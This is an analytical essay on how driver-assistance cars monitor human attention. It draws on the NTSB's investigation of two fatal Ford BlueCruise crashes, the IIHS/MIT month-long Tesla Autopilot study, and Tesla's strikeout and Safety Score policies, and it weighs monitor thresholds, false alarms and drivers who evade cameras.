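Crash reports are badly suited to showing whether a few drivers cause most of the danger. NHTSA's reporting rule covers Level 2 crashes in which somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was involved. Makers can report only the crashes they hear about, which helps explain why Tesla filed about 85 per cent of the reports. Of the 19 other makers in the NTSB's count, nine filed fewer than ten each.

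Those low numbers are hard to believe. A study that excluded Tesla and covered makers of 80 per cent of the US passenger fleet found that 54 per cent of 2023 models had lane centring, and so could drive at Level 2. Of the 35 reports Ford filed, 16 came from the driver or the driver's representative. A driver who was texting or asleep has a reason not to mention that the system was on. The crashes missing from the database may therefore include many involving the least vigilant drivers, which would make lapses look more evenly spread among drivers than they are.

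Even a complete list of crashes would not show whether a few drivers cause most of the danger. Hardly any driver would appear in it twice, and crash reports do not include how far people drive with the system on. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report those miles. The NTSB closed that request in March 2026 and graded NHTSA's response unacceptable. It replaced the request with two recommendations, on crash notification and data recording, but neither covers mileage.

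The recordings are also too short to show whether a driver's inattention was a habit. The driver monitor in the San Antonio Ford kept 5 seconds of detailed glance data, and the BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car was designed to keep 2 seconds before a crash. A driver who looked away once in an hour and one who looked away all evening could leave the same record. NHTSA has lengthened the required crash recording from 5 to 20 seconds, but the rule still doesn't cover partial automation. The EU requires recorders to cover the state of a car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which is better for reconstructing that crash but doesn't show how the driver usually behaves.

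To settle the question, researchers would need data organized by driver rather than by crash. For a large sample of drivers, they would need the distance each person drove with the system on, the length of every look away from the road, and the length of the looks back in between. They would need the same measurements from the same people driving manually on similar roads, over at least two separate periods. They would also need to record near-crashes, since crashes are too rare to compare individuals. Carmakers whose cars have driver-facing cameras are in the best position to collect these data. They could publish them without identifying anyone, in a table showing the share of long-glance time that comes from the worst 5 per cent of drivers and how many of those drivers are still in that group a few months later.

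If long glances away from the road are spread widely among drivers, a uniform safeguard that suits ordinary drivers would cover most of the danger. If the same few drivers produce most of them month after month, a driver's record would be a good guide to who needs stricter treatment. If a few drivers produce most of them but which drivers they are keeps changing, as it often did in the SHRP 2 data, records would identify many of those drivers too late, and the car would have to rely on what its sensors detect about the driver at the time.

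## Whether a monitor can catch inattention without burdening attentive drivers

Because a driver's record often identifies the danger too late, much depends on what the car can detect during the drive. The Ford Mustang Mach-Es in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 each had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's gaze. In both cars, the software rated the driver as attentive throughout the five seconds before impact. The NTSB traced the two errors to different flaws. Both look fixable, but a stricter monitor may give more alerts to drivers who are watching the road.

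### San Antonio: short glances at a screen

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home from San Antonio to Houston on Interstate 10 in a Ford Mach-E, which he had bought new and driven nearly 12,000 miles. The car was in hands-free mode, doing about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone, and he was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane, probably with some of its rear lights on. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him had noticed it in time to change lanes. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." His car hit the Honda without braking, and the Honda's driver died.

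Data that the car sent to Ford show that it chimed 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Ford's monitor starts a timer when the driver's gaze leaves the windshield. After 5 seconds it shows a visual warning and sounds a chime, but if the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes 3 seconds after the visual warning. Each chime therefore followed a look away of 5 or 8 seconds. The driver later told Ford that he did not recall any alerts and had definitely been paying attention to the road.

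The monitor also took one still image of him, 2 seconds before impact. His left eye appears closed, his right eye is partly open and his head is turned slightly to the right. The gaze data indicate that he was in the middle of a glance at the screen at that moment, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, although from the image alone he could be falling asleep.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, probably on a phone

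At 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode through a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Her blood also contained the active compound in cannabis. The car chimed 26 seconds before the crash and registered her eyes on the road within 3 seconds of the chime. For the last 5 seconds, it recorded her as looking at the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence.

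The still image from this car shows her sitting upright with both eyes open, holding the edge of a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone. Her call records show no call or text at that moment, but they would not show app use, and investigators could not examine the phone.

To test whether the monitor would have detected a phone, investigators seated a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the crash image, and had him hold a 6-by-3-inch phone at the top of the wheel. When he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the software recorded him as looking through the windshield. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, it correctly recorded him as looking at the instrument panel. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see objects between the wheel and the windshield. The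 test involved only one man in a parked car, but it shows that the blind spot exists.

### Three rules for the same five seconds

Monitors can use gaze data in several ways. Ford's single-glance timer measures each look away from the road separately. An accumulated-glance count adds up looks away over a longer period. A glance buffer, such as the well-known AttenD algorithm, works like a small tank that drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks at the road. The car alerts the driver when the tank is empty.

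In his last five seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The three rules give very different results for this pattern.

| Rule | Effect of looking back at the road | Result for the San Antonio driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's timer: 5 seconds in one look | A look of 0.2 seconds resets it | No alert in the last 5 seconds |
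| Euro NCAP's count: 10 seconds away in any 30 | A look of 2 seconds resets it | Uncertain, because the car did not record all his earlier glances |
| Glance buffer holding 2 seconds | It refills gradually | Alert 2.3 seconds before impact, or earlier |

Ford's timer never got past 1.6 seconds. The monitor also stored a separate rating of the driver's gaze pattern over time, which also classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Measuring a gaze pattern does little good if the software counts a fifth-of-a-second glance at the road nearly as much as a proper look.

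Euro NCAP's count is harder to apply. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit of 10. It adds the two long looks that set off the chimes, at 5 or 8 seconds each, to the 4 seconds at the end. But the first chime came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the look that triggered it happened before the 30 seconds began. Leaving out that earlier part gives a total of 10 to 13 seconds, which only just reaches the limit, plus any shorter glances that the car did not record.

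The reset matters more. The driver had at least 13 seconds between the first chime and the start of his next long look, and he probably spent 2 of them looking steadily at the road, which would have set the count back to zero until that look began. If the second long look lasted 8 seconds, and he did not watch the road for 2 full seconds after the second chime, the count would have reached 10 about 2.6 seconds before impact. If it lasted 5 seconds, the count would have ended just short of the limit. If he did watch the road for 2 seconds after the second chime, the count would have reached only 4. The rule fits his behaviour much better than Ford's timer does, but it might not have alerted him.

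This calculation assumes that the buffer holds 2 seconds, drains in real time while the driver looks away, and refills at the same rate once the eyes return to the road, after a 0.1-second delay for refocusing. If the buffer was full at 5 seconds before impact, the first glance at the screen would have drained it to 0.6 seconds. The look back at the road would have raised it to 0.9 seconds, and the second glance would have emptied it 2.3 seconds before impact.

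Assuming a full buffer is generous, because the driver had just finished a long look away. His car last sent data to Ford 6 seconds before the crash. It sends such data when a monitoring variable changes, so this may be when he looked up after the second chime. If so, the buffer would have held only 0.9 seconds at the start of the final five seconds and would have run out 4.1 seconds before impact.

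None of the three rules would have produced an alert in the last five seconds in Philadelphia. A rule based on time spent looking away cannot work if the software records the driver as looking at the road.

### What an alert leaves time for

An alert can come too late to prevent a death. At 74.7 mph, a car covers about 250 feet in 2.3 seconds. Drivers in the simulator study by Horrey and Wickens took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard after a short glance inside the car. If the San Antonio driver had responded that fast and braked as hard as the car could, he would still have hit the Honda at about 60 mph. With a response time of 2 seconds, he would have hit it at more than 70 mph. Both figures assume braking at 1 g after the 0.2 seconds that the brakes need to build up force. He might have steered around the Honda, as the driver ahead did, although she had been watching the road.

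An alert 4.1 seconds before impact would have given him about 450 feet, enough to stop even with a 2-second response. How much a stricter rule helps can therefore depend on a difference of less than 2 seconds, and on how the driver was behaving before the final glances began.

Both calculations assume that he would have looked up, recognised that the Honda was stationary and braked at once. A chime only prompts a driver to look at the road. He had already received two, looked up both times, and gone back to the screen.

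Automatic braking can begin without waiting for the driver to react. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began hard braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. In crash research the NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 per cent at 74 mph and under 1 per cent at 39 mph. Automatic braking that began 100 feet after the buffer's alert would therefore have done more good than a quick human response to the alert.

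From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to brake automatically for stopped vehicles, including at night, at speeds up to about 90 mph. They will have to avoid the collision completely only at speeds up to 62 mph. Drivers of these cars will still need to pay attention on fast roads, but lapses that a monitor misses should become less deadly.

### What the stricter rules ask of attentive drivers

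A rule that catches the San Antonio driver may also catch people who are driving reasonably well. Suppose a driver enters an address with glances of 1.5 seconds and looks back at the road for 1.5 seconds between them. The buffer loses slightly more during each glance than it regains between glances, and it runs out at the end of the sixth, when the driver has looked away for a total of 9 seconds. Euro NCAP's count would reach its limit during the seventh glance.

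This driver would stay within all three of NHTSA's limits for using a built-in device, so whether the alert is false depends on the designer's standard. NHTSA wrote its limits for a person who is also steering, which forces regular looks at the road. When the car steers, an alert after 9 seconds of typing is easier to justify, even if the driver resents it.

The driver can also easily avoid an alert under either rule by looking at the road for 2 seconds between glances away, which refills the buffer and restarts Euro NCAP's count each time. In effect, the buffer only requires drivers to look at the road for slightly longer than they look away.

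Mirror checks are a bigger problem. Ford's software counts a glance anywhere but the front windshield as looking away, even a glance through a side window. That hardly matters with a 5-second timer. With a 2-second buffer, a driver who checks a mirror for 0.8 seconds, the road for 0.5, a side window for 1.0, the road for 0.5 and the mirror again for 0.8 has only 0.2 seconds left. A slightly slower driver would get an alert for checking the way driving instructors teach. Designers can make the buffer drain later or more slowly when the driver looks at a mirror, especially with the indicator on. But the software then has to measure precisely where the driver is looking, and Ford's gaze tracking can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the windshield.

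### Weighing a missed lapse against a false alarm

Designers need a way to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional lapse caught. DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki argue in their unpublished University of Waterloo paper, *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (2020), that researchers have mostly avoided this decision. All the studies of monitoring software they knew of treated false alarms and missed lapses as equally bad, usually without saying so.

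Their alternative uses the F-score, a standard measure from information retrieval: F = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R). Recall, R, is the share of real lapses that draw an alert, and precision, P, is the share of alerts that are correct. A larger β gives recall more weight. They propose setting β to the harm from a missed lapse divided by the harm from a false alarm.

The choice of β can change which threshold scores higher. For the careful driver in the earlier base-rate example, who is inattentive 2 per cent of the time, the stricter threshold has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.49, while the looser one has a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.78. With β at 1, the looser threshold scores 0.82 and the stricter one 0.65. With β at 5, the stricter threshold scores higher, at 0.92 to 0.87.

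Their definition of β needs correcting, though, because the formula squares β. A value of 5 therefore counts a missed lapse 25 times as heavily as a false alarm. A designer who thinks a missed lapse is five times as bad should set β to the square root of 5, about 2.2, and with that value the looser threshold scores slightly better. A designer who followed the paper's definition would choose a stricter monitor than they intended.

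Ford already weighs errors by their consequences elsewhere in the Mach-E. Automatic emergency braking acts only at the system's highest confidence level, while the collision warning has no such requirement. By the same reasoning, an attention reminder should need little certainty, unless the number of reminders becomes a problem.

### Whether drivers stop heeding alerts

DiMatteo and colleagues think that even a monitor that catches every lapse could fail because of the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead drivers to ignore alerts. For the careful driver, the stricter threshold catches only slightly more lapses than the looser one, 190 in 200 compared with 174. If its extra false alarms lead the driver to ignore even 9 per cent more of the alerts, the stricter threshold corrects fewer lapses.

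However, they do not measure this effect, and say only that alerts probably become less effective with repetition. They propose an experiment to measure how quickly an alert loses its effect as it becomes more frequent. That would be the right test if it ran for months with real drivers.

The driving studies so far do not settle the question. Tesla drivers in the month-long study responded to alerts faster as the weeks went on, the opposite of what the argument predicts. The Volvo drivers with the most insistent alerts were the most distracted, but they had also been recruited and trained differently. The San Antonio driver did respond to alerts. Earlier in his trip, the car twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel, and both times it detected them within 2 seconds. The alerts seem to have worked each time, but their effect wore off within seconds, and fewer false alarms would not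 have fixed that.

Evidence on acceptance is also indirect. The Delft students' ratings suggest that people prefer fewer interruptions, but don't show whether interruptions would make them give up the feature. Many of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners in the 2022 IIHS survey said that the car had at some point blocked them from using the feature, and they were still using it. But the survey covered only regular users, so it left out any owners who had stopped using the feature out of annoyance.

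A strict monitor probably annoys drivers less if they can tell why it gave an alert and how to avoid the next one. A buffer has an advantage here because a small gauge on the instrument panel could show it draining, but drivers might watch the gauge instead of the road.

### Better sensors or a different threshold

A better sensor can reduce both kinds of error because it separates attentive from inattentive moments more clearly. Suppose a new camera moves the two score curves in the base-rate example 20 per cent further apart. The table gives results for the careful driver over 10,000 moments, 200 of them inattentive.

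| Monitor | Missed lapses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original sensor, original threshold | 10 | 196 |
| Original sensor, looser threshold | 26 | 49 |
| Better sensor, threshold set between the two | 4 | 80 |

The size of the improvement is an assumption, but research systems have become more accurate with extra data. DiMatteo and colleagues describe a system by Fridman and others that estimated whether a driver was fit to supervise. Its accuracy rose from about 62 per cent to about 92 per cent as the researchers added inputs such as heart rate, posture and facial expression. The extra data also slowed each estimate, so a crash could happen between two estimates. A more accurate monitor may be no better if it responds a second later in a car travelling at 110 feet per second.

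Designers can also improve a monitor by making better use of what its sensor already measures. Ford's camera recorded every glance the San Antonio driver made in the last five seconds before the crash, so a buffer would have needed only different software. A buffer could also give fewer needless alerts than a very short single-glance timer, which would go off during every slow mirror check.

Shortening Ford's timer from 5 seconds to 1 would not have fixed the Philadelphia blind spot, because the software never started the timer. The car needs to detect the phone, for example with a second camera or software that recognises the hands and forearms of someone holding an object at the top of the wheel. That would catch the phone user without bothering drivers whose hands are empty.

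### Inattention that a camera cannot see

Some inattentive drivers look at the road while their minds wander. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard coming and did nothing because they expected the car to deal with it. Gaze data would look normal in both cases, so no gaze threshold would catch these drivers.

Laboratory studies suggest that this kind of inattention is common among people who supervise automation. DiMatteo and colleagues describe an experiment by Saxby and others in which 168 people spent 30 minutes either steering a simulated car through gusting wind or supervising one that drove itself. Everyone then drove manually for four minutes, knowing that an emergency was coming. Those who had been supervising crashed more often, although the others had worked harder. In another experiment, Casner and others warned 16 professional pilots that faults would occur, then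 had them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots had far more training than any car buyer gets, yet only one finished without a mistake. Most of the others noticed what was wrong but did not respond as well as they should have.

Automation also removes some of the evidence a car could use. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it doesn't work in hands-free mode, when a sleepy driver may be more likely to drift off because there is less to do.

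The remaining option is to check attention by giving the driver something to do. DiMatteo and colleagues suggest that a car which detects inattention could hand back part of the driving, for example by switching off cruise control. This would re-engage the driver and should not lose its effect with repetition, as a chime might. An abrupt handover to someone asleep or drunk could cause a crash, so they would have the car announce the change and wait for the driver to confirm it. In their example, the driver confirms by touching the centre screen. That would take the driver's eyes off the road, so a button on the steering wheel would be safer.

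## Whether drivers learn to get round the safeguards

A safeguard may work less well after a month, once the driver knows how long the car waits before giving an alert and how little it takes to end one. Many drivers learn this unintentionally. A few try to defeat the monitor, and a safeguard that works for careless drivers may do nothing to stop those who do this on purpose.

### A month with Autopilot

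The month-long study of 14 Tesla drivers by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded this learning in detail. The cars ran 2021 and 2022 software, which judged attention by the force on the steering wheel. They had driver-facing cameras, but Autopilot did not yet use them for monitoring.

Mueller and colleagues counted 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Of these, 98 per cent ended at the silent first stage, usually because the driver nudged the wheel. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

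About half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. They were obeying Tesla's rule but holding the wheel too still for the sensor to detect. Eight of the nine lockouts for which the video showed the driver's hands also began this way. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road, because they appeared on the centre screen. Drivers looked at the road for 77 per cent of the 10 seconds before a first-stage reminder and 56 per cent of the time it was showing.

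| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

First-stage reminders became 26 per cent more frequent, while escalations fell by 64 per cent. Each reminder was shorter, but the time with one showing per 1,000 miles still rose by about 13 per cent (calculated from the table). The fall in escalations is based on only 38 events in the first week and 9 in the last.

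Drivers' behaviour around the reminders also changed between week 1 and week 4. From 10 seconds before a reminder began to 10 seconds after it ended, the share of time with no hand on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Time spent on phones, food, conversation and other things unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Time looking down or over the shoulder also rose by 9 points, but time looking at the centre screen fell by 8, so the share of time with eyes on the road probably changed little.

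Drivers who had let go of the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back in both the first week and the last. But in the last week, they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder ended.

### What the drivers learned

Mueller told IIHS that escalating alerts are very effective at changing what drivers do, and the data support this. Within about a week, people who had never used the system learned the alert sequence and began to stop it before the loud stages. Even the driver with 12 lockouts began to respond faster. If the alerts didn't affect drivers' behavior, escalations should have stayed level or risen as the novelty wore off.

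Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do just that. On this reading, the drivers were learning how long they could do something else before the car alerted them, which the researchers call a window of opportunity. Earlier work they cite found that people develop an internal timer for attention reminders after fairly brief exposure.

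Both readings fit the same data because the car required drivers to apply force to the steering wheel, and they got better at doing so. Whether they also became safer depends on what they did between nudges.

Between the first week and the last, drivers had about 26 more first-stage reminders for every escalation they avoided. A rough calculation shows that whether this made them safer depends on how long the extra looks away lasted. Suppose each avoided escalation would have been a single look away of 18 seconds, the average length of an escalated alert, and each extra reminder marks a look away of 2 seconds. On the earlier assumption that only the time beyond the first 1.5 seconds of a look is dangerous, the long look contains 16.5 dangerous seconds and the 26 short ones contain 13 in total, so the drivers are slightly safer. If the extra looks last 3 seconds, they contain 39 dangerous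 seconds and the drivers are much worse off.

The study can't show which is closer. It coded behaviour only around alerts, so it doesn't show how attentive the drivers were over a whole trip. Sunglasses, darkness and other problems left the researchers without glance data for about a third of the first-stage reminders and more than half of the escalations. The drivers were getting used to a new car as well as a new system, and four weeks may be too short for habits to settle. IIHS adds that short lapses could become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The Volvo drivers in the parallel study, who had to keep their hands on the wheel, also spent a lot of time on other things.

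### Drivers whom the camera does not catch

A camera that follows the driver's eyes should make a token nudge of the wheel much less useful. Digital Trends reports that a cabin camera has been Tesla's main monitor since 2024. But according to Tesla's owner's manual, camera monitoring does not activate when something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Electrek reported in July 2026 that the car then falls back on checking for force at the wheel. A driver wearing sunglasses on a bright day may therefore be monitored in roughly the same way as the 14 volunteers, without having tried to avoid the camera.

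Other drivers do try to get round the safeguards. NBC News identified 43 videos of apparently sleeping Tesla drivers, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Raja Krishnamoorthi's office. NBC also reported on videos apparently showing drivers using laptops or watching films. Some drivers told NBC that they had evaded the camera by hiding their eyes or blocking its view. NBC also found 13 fines for dangerous use of the driver-assistance system, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

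The videos are good evidence that a Tesla can carry an apparently sleeping driver at speed, but they don't show how often it happens. People post what is shocking, some clips may be staged, and there is no count of uneventful miles for comparison. A clip of a driver with closed eyes also doesn't show whether the driver had defeated the monitor, the monitor had failed, or an alert came moments later. The rise in 2026 may partly reflect more cars with the feature and more people looking for sleeping drivers.

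Krishnamoorthi's letter to the transportation secretary, dated 9 September, asked for answers by the end of the month. He asked whether NHTSA sees the videos as a sign of a systemic problem, what Tesla has told it about such behaviour, and what data it has on inattention in crashes since January 2024. He also asked how well the camera works when it cannot see the driver's eyes, and what findings would lead NHTSA to call the monitoring a safety defect. Tesla, NHTSA and the Transportation Department did not immediately comment, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

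The question about defects is the most useful of these, because American law holds carmakers responsible for foreseeable misuse but doesn't specify how much of it a driver monitor may fail to stop. The federal investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas mentioned in the letter won't answer this question. It examines whether the cars recognise when glare, dust or similar conditions have reduced their view of the road, and has little to do with how they monitor drivers.

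### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into four closed lanes of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The California Highway Patrol had marked the closure with flares and cones while officers dealt with a fatal crash from an hour earlier. The crash injured two officers inside the patrol car, and KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that two more standing behind it ran out of the way. The driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, and they said he was not drunk.

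Much of this account still depends on the driver's word. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) finds that local reports disagree on whether investigators had established that the system was active. It also cites a report by the San Francisco news site SFGATE that the brakes came on one or two seconds before impact, which leaves open whether the driver or the car applied them. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) reports that the Highway Patrol had not said whether the system was on throughout. A week after the crash, Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) noted that the Highway Patrol had also not said whether the car gave any alerts or the driver responded to them.

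The car's data could support several accounts of the crash. If the camera was monitoring him, either it missed his closed eyes or he slept through the alerts, in which case the car should have slowed down. If the camera wasn't monitoring him, perhaps because the cabin was too dark, the car could rely only on the steering check. If Full Self-Driving was off, the crash has no bearing on its safeguards. None of these accounts suggests that he had tried to fool the monitor. A driver who trusts the car enough to keep driving while tired can fall asleep without having learned to get round the safeguards.

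### Giving the driver something to do

Alerts and cameras check whether a driver is ready to act, but drivers can learn to pass these checks without being ready. Designers can instead leave drivers part of the driving, which they can do well only by paying attention.

Cooperative steering, the shared control that the NTSB prefers, is the best-studied version. It lets a driver move the car a little within its lane while the system keeps steering. Systems without it, such as the Autopilot that IIHS tested, stop steering when the driver steers. The driver then has to switch Autopilot back on. GM's Super Cruise can resume by itself, but only after the driver has brought the car back to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

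This may help to explain the nudges in the month-long study. A Tesla driver had to turn the wheel enough to end a reminder, but steering properly would switch the feature off, so the easiest response was a movement too small to steer the car.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation from Ford, Nissan and Infiniti, GM and Tesla. Ford's and Nissan's systems allow cooperative steering, while GM's and Tesla's do not. Participants watched videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint with the system on and said what they would do. One video showed a clear road. In another, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In the most alarming, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane.

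| Owners with cooperative steering, compared with the others | Clear road | Trailer on the line | Weaving trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they would steer to one side of the lane | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Say they would keep their hands off the wheel | Similar | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

Most participants thought their own system was cooperative, whether or not it was. Their answers still differed by system, so Mueller suggests that the design affects people even when they misunderstand it. She thinks the nuisance of switching a system back on may discourage drivers from intervening.

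These are statements about what people would do, not observations of what they did. The percentages are relative, so a 40 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 50 drivers in 100 to 30, or from 5 to 3. Buyers of the four makes also differ in ways other than the steering systems in their cars. The result is not simply a contrast between hands-free and hands-on cars, though, because each side of the comparison included one make of each kind.

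Cooperative steering still helps most when the driver's hands are on the wheel. Ford combines it with hands-free driving. A driver who sees a trailer weaving may well take the wheel, but an inattentive driver may not see it. The San Antonio driver's BlueCruise would have let him steer around the stopped Honda without resistance, but he was looking at a screen.

### Careless drivers and determined ones

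Careless drivers aren't trying to beat the monitor and will usually respond when interrupted, whereas determined drivers know what the monitor measures and supply it. The table gives a judgement, based on the evidence so far, of how well each safeguard works with both kinds of driver.

| Safeguard | Careless driver | Determined driver |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-force check | Weak, because nudging becomes a habit | Very weak, because force on the wheel is easy to supply |
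| Camera that tracks the eyes | Good against long looks away, but poor if the eyes are hidden by chance | Weak if hiding the eyes leads to an easier check |
| Escalating alerts | Good at ending long lapses, less good at preventing short ones | Weak once the driver knows what ends them |
| Cooperative steering | Probably helpful with hands on the wheel | Little effect, since the driver can decline to steer |
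| Speed cap, or emergency braking that stays on | Good within the limits of the sensors | Good, unless the driver can change the setting |

The safeguard in the bottom row holds up best because it doesn't depend on measuring the driver. The camera has the most room for improvement, since its main weakness is how the car responds when the camera loses sight of the driver's eyes. A carmaker could have the car treat a hidden face as inattention and alert the driver straight away, which would remove most of the reason to hide it.

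### Strict settings and adaptive ones

A uniform setting is easier to learn because it is the same every day. If the setting is strict, though, this learning may be harmless. A driver who learns that the car chimes after 3 seconds of looking away, and who looks back at the road in time to avoid the chime, is doing more or less what the designer wanted.

That works only if ending the alert takes real attention. In the Tesla study, drivers who let go of the wheel after an alert did so after 1.6 seconds on average. The table covers a driver who takes 3 seconds to respond to each alert and returns to a phone as soon as the car allows it. It shows how much of the trip this driver would spend inattentive if 1.6 seconds of attention were enough to end the alert, and if the car required 10 seconds and repeated the alert immediately when the driver gave less.

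| Wait before the alert | 1.6 seconds of attention is enough | Car demands 10 seconds of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 89% | 57% |
| 2 seconds | 76% | 33% |

Cutting the wait from 10 seconds to 2 helps less here than requiring a longer look at the road. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of the shorter wait, which also breaks up long looks away from the road, the most dangerous kind. Excluding the first 1.5 seconds of each look away makes the two changes about equal, at 53 and 50 per cent. A strict timer with an easy reset still leaves the driver inattentive for most of the trip, and the driver would learn to adapt to it.

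Adaptive timing is harder to learn, but varying the timing isn't enough. Autopilot already changed the timing and skipped stages according to the driver's behaviour and the road, and the volunteers still learned to anticipate the alerts. Mueller and colleagues suggest a further step, which they call speculative. The car could also consider how often a driver had set off alerts during the trip, how far they had escalated, how long ago the last one was and what the driver did once it ended. Somebody who went straight back to a phone would get an earlier or louder alert next time, and knowing the usual timing wouldn't help.

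Safeguards that relax under certain conditions are easier to exploit, because drivers can learn what those conditions are. Teslarati found Full Self-Driving much more tolerant of phone use in its Standard speed profile than in the faster Hurry profile, so a driver who wants to read messages can just pick Standard.

The choice between strict and adaptive safeguards matters much less for a driver determined to get round them, and an adaptive system can make things worse. If he has fooled the sensor, the car records hours of perfect attention, and a system that relaxes its checks after a good record will keep relaxing them. Treating hidden eyes as inattention prevents this in both strict and adaptive systems, but a careful driver in sunglasses would then lose the use of the feature unless the maker fits a camera that can see through the lenses.

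## Whether to refuse the feature to drivers who do not pay attention

If alerts do not change a driver's behavior, the car can stop steering for him. This requires a monitor good enough to detect his inattention. He can still drive the same car by hand, and if he does, whether anyone is safer depends on how well he drives.

### How cars refuse

Every driver must meet some conditions before the feature will start. Under Tesla's European manual, owners must watch a tutorial and pass a short quiz before they first use Full Self-Driving. The system will not pull out of a parking space unless a suitable driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and it switches off if the driver releases the belt while the car is moving. Many systems had weaker requirements in 2024. Of 14 systems, IIHS rated eight "poor" and only three "good" for safety features, a category that covers seat belts and emergency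 braking.

A lockout depends on what the driver does. Tesla turns the feature off for the rest of the drive after the driver has ignored several warnings, and calls this a strikeout. After five strikeouts, or three on older cars that check only for force at the wheel, Tesla suspends the feature for a week. During the suspension, the car keeps cruise control and its crash-avoidance features but won't steer itself. Drivers who use a device to fool the monitor may lose the feature permanently.

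Tesla forgives a strikeout after 3.5 days without another. The period was seven days until September 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025). Under the old rule, a driver who got a strikeout every four days would have reached five on the seventeenth day. Now each strikeout lapses before the next, so the same driver can get about 90 a year without a suspension.

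These terms also miss drivers who respond to alerts. Both Ford drivers in the fatal BlueCruise crashes looked up when the car chimed, so a lockout for ignoring warnings would not have applied to either of them. Ford would have suspended them only if it counted every alert, including those the driver obeyed.

### Tesla's driving score and its penalties

For about a year, Tesla also chose which drivers could have the feature. By autumn 2021, roughly 2,000 people had the Full Self-Driving beta, a test version, and most were employees or enthusiasts. That September, Tesla began giving owners a Safety Score out of 100, which fell for hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, collision warnings and Autopilot lockouts. Carscoops reported that on 11 October Tesla released the beta to owners with a perfect score over 100 miles, about 1,000 people by Elon Musk's count.

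Tesla then lowered the required score to 80, and by mid-September 2022 more than 160,000 owners in the United States and Canada had the software, according to MobileSyrup. On 24 November 2022 Musk opened it to anyone in North America who had paid for it.

The score was a poor test of how well someone would supervise the system. Four of its five factors measured how people drove by hand, and someone who drives smoothly can still get bored when the car does the steering. Drivers who knew Tesla was scoring them could also easily drive carefully for a hundred miles. Koopman, quoted by autoevolution at the time, objected that it was really a risk score based on correlations, like those insurers use. But the score did keep some people out before they had done anything dangerous with the system, whereas strikeouts work only afterwards.

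Penalties for people already admitted have become milder too. According to Not a Tesla App, a site that follows Tesla's software, early testers who got three strikes lost access until Tesla reset their counts.

| Stage | Strikeouts before suspension | Length of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Early beta | Three | Until Tesla reset the counts |
| Later in the beta | Five, or three without a cabin camera | Until Tesla reset the counts |
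| Software version 2022.44.30.5 | Same | About two weeks |
| Manuals in 2026 | Same | One week |

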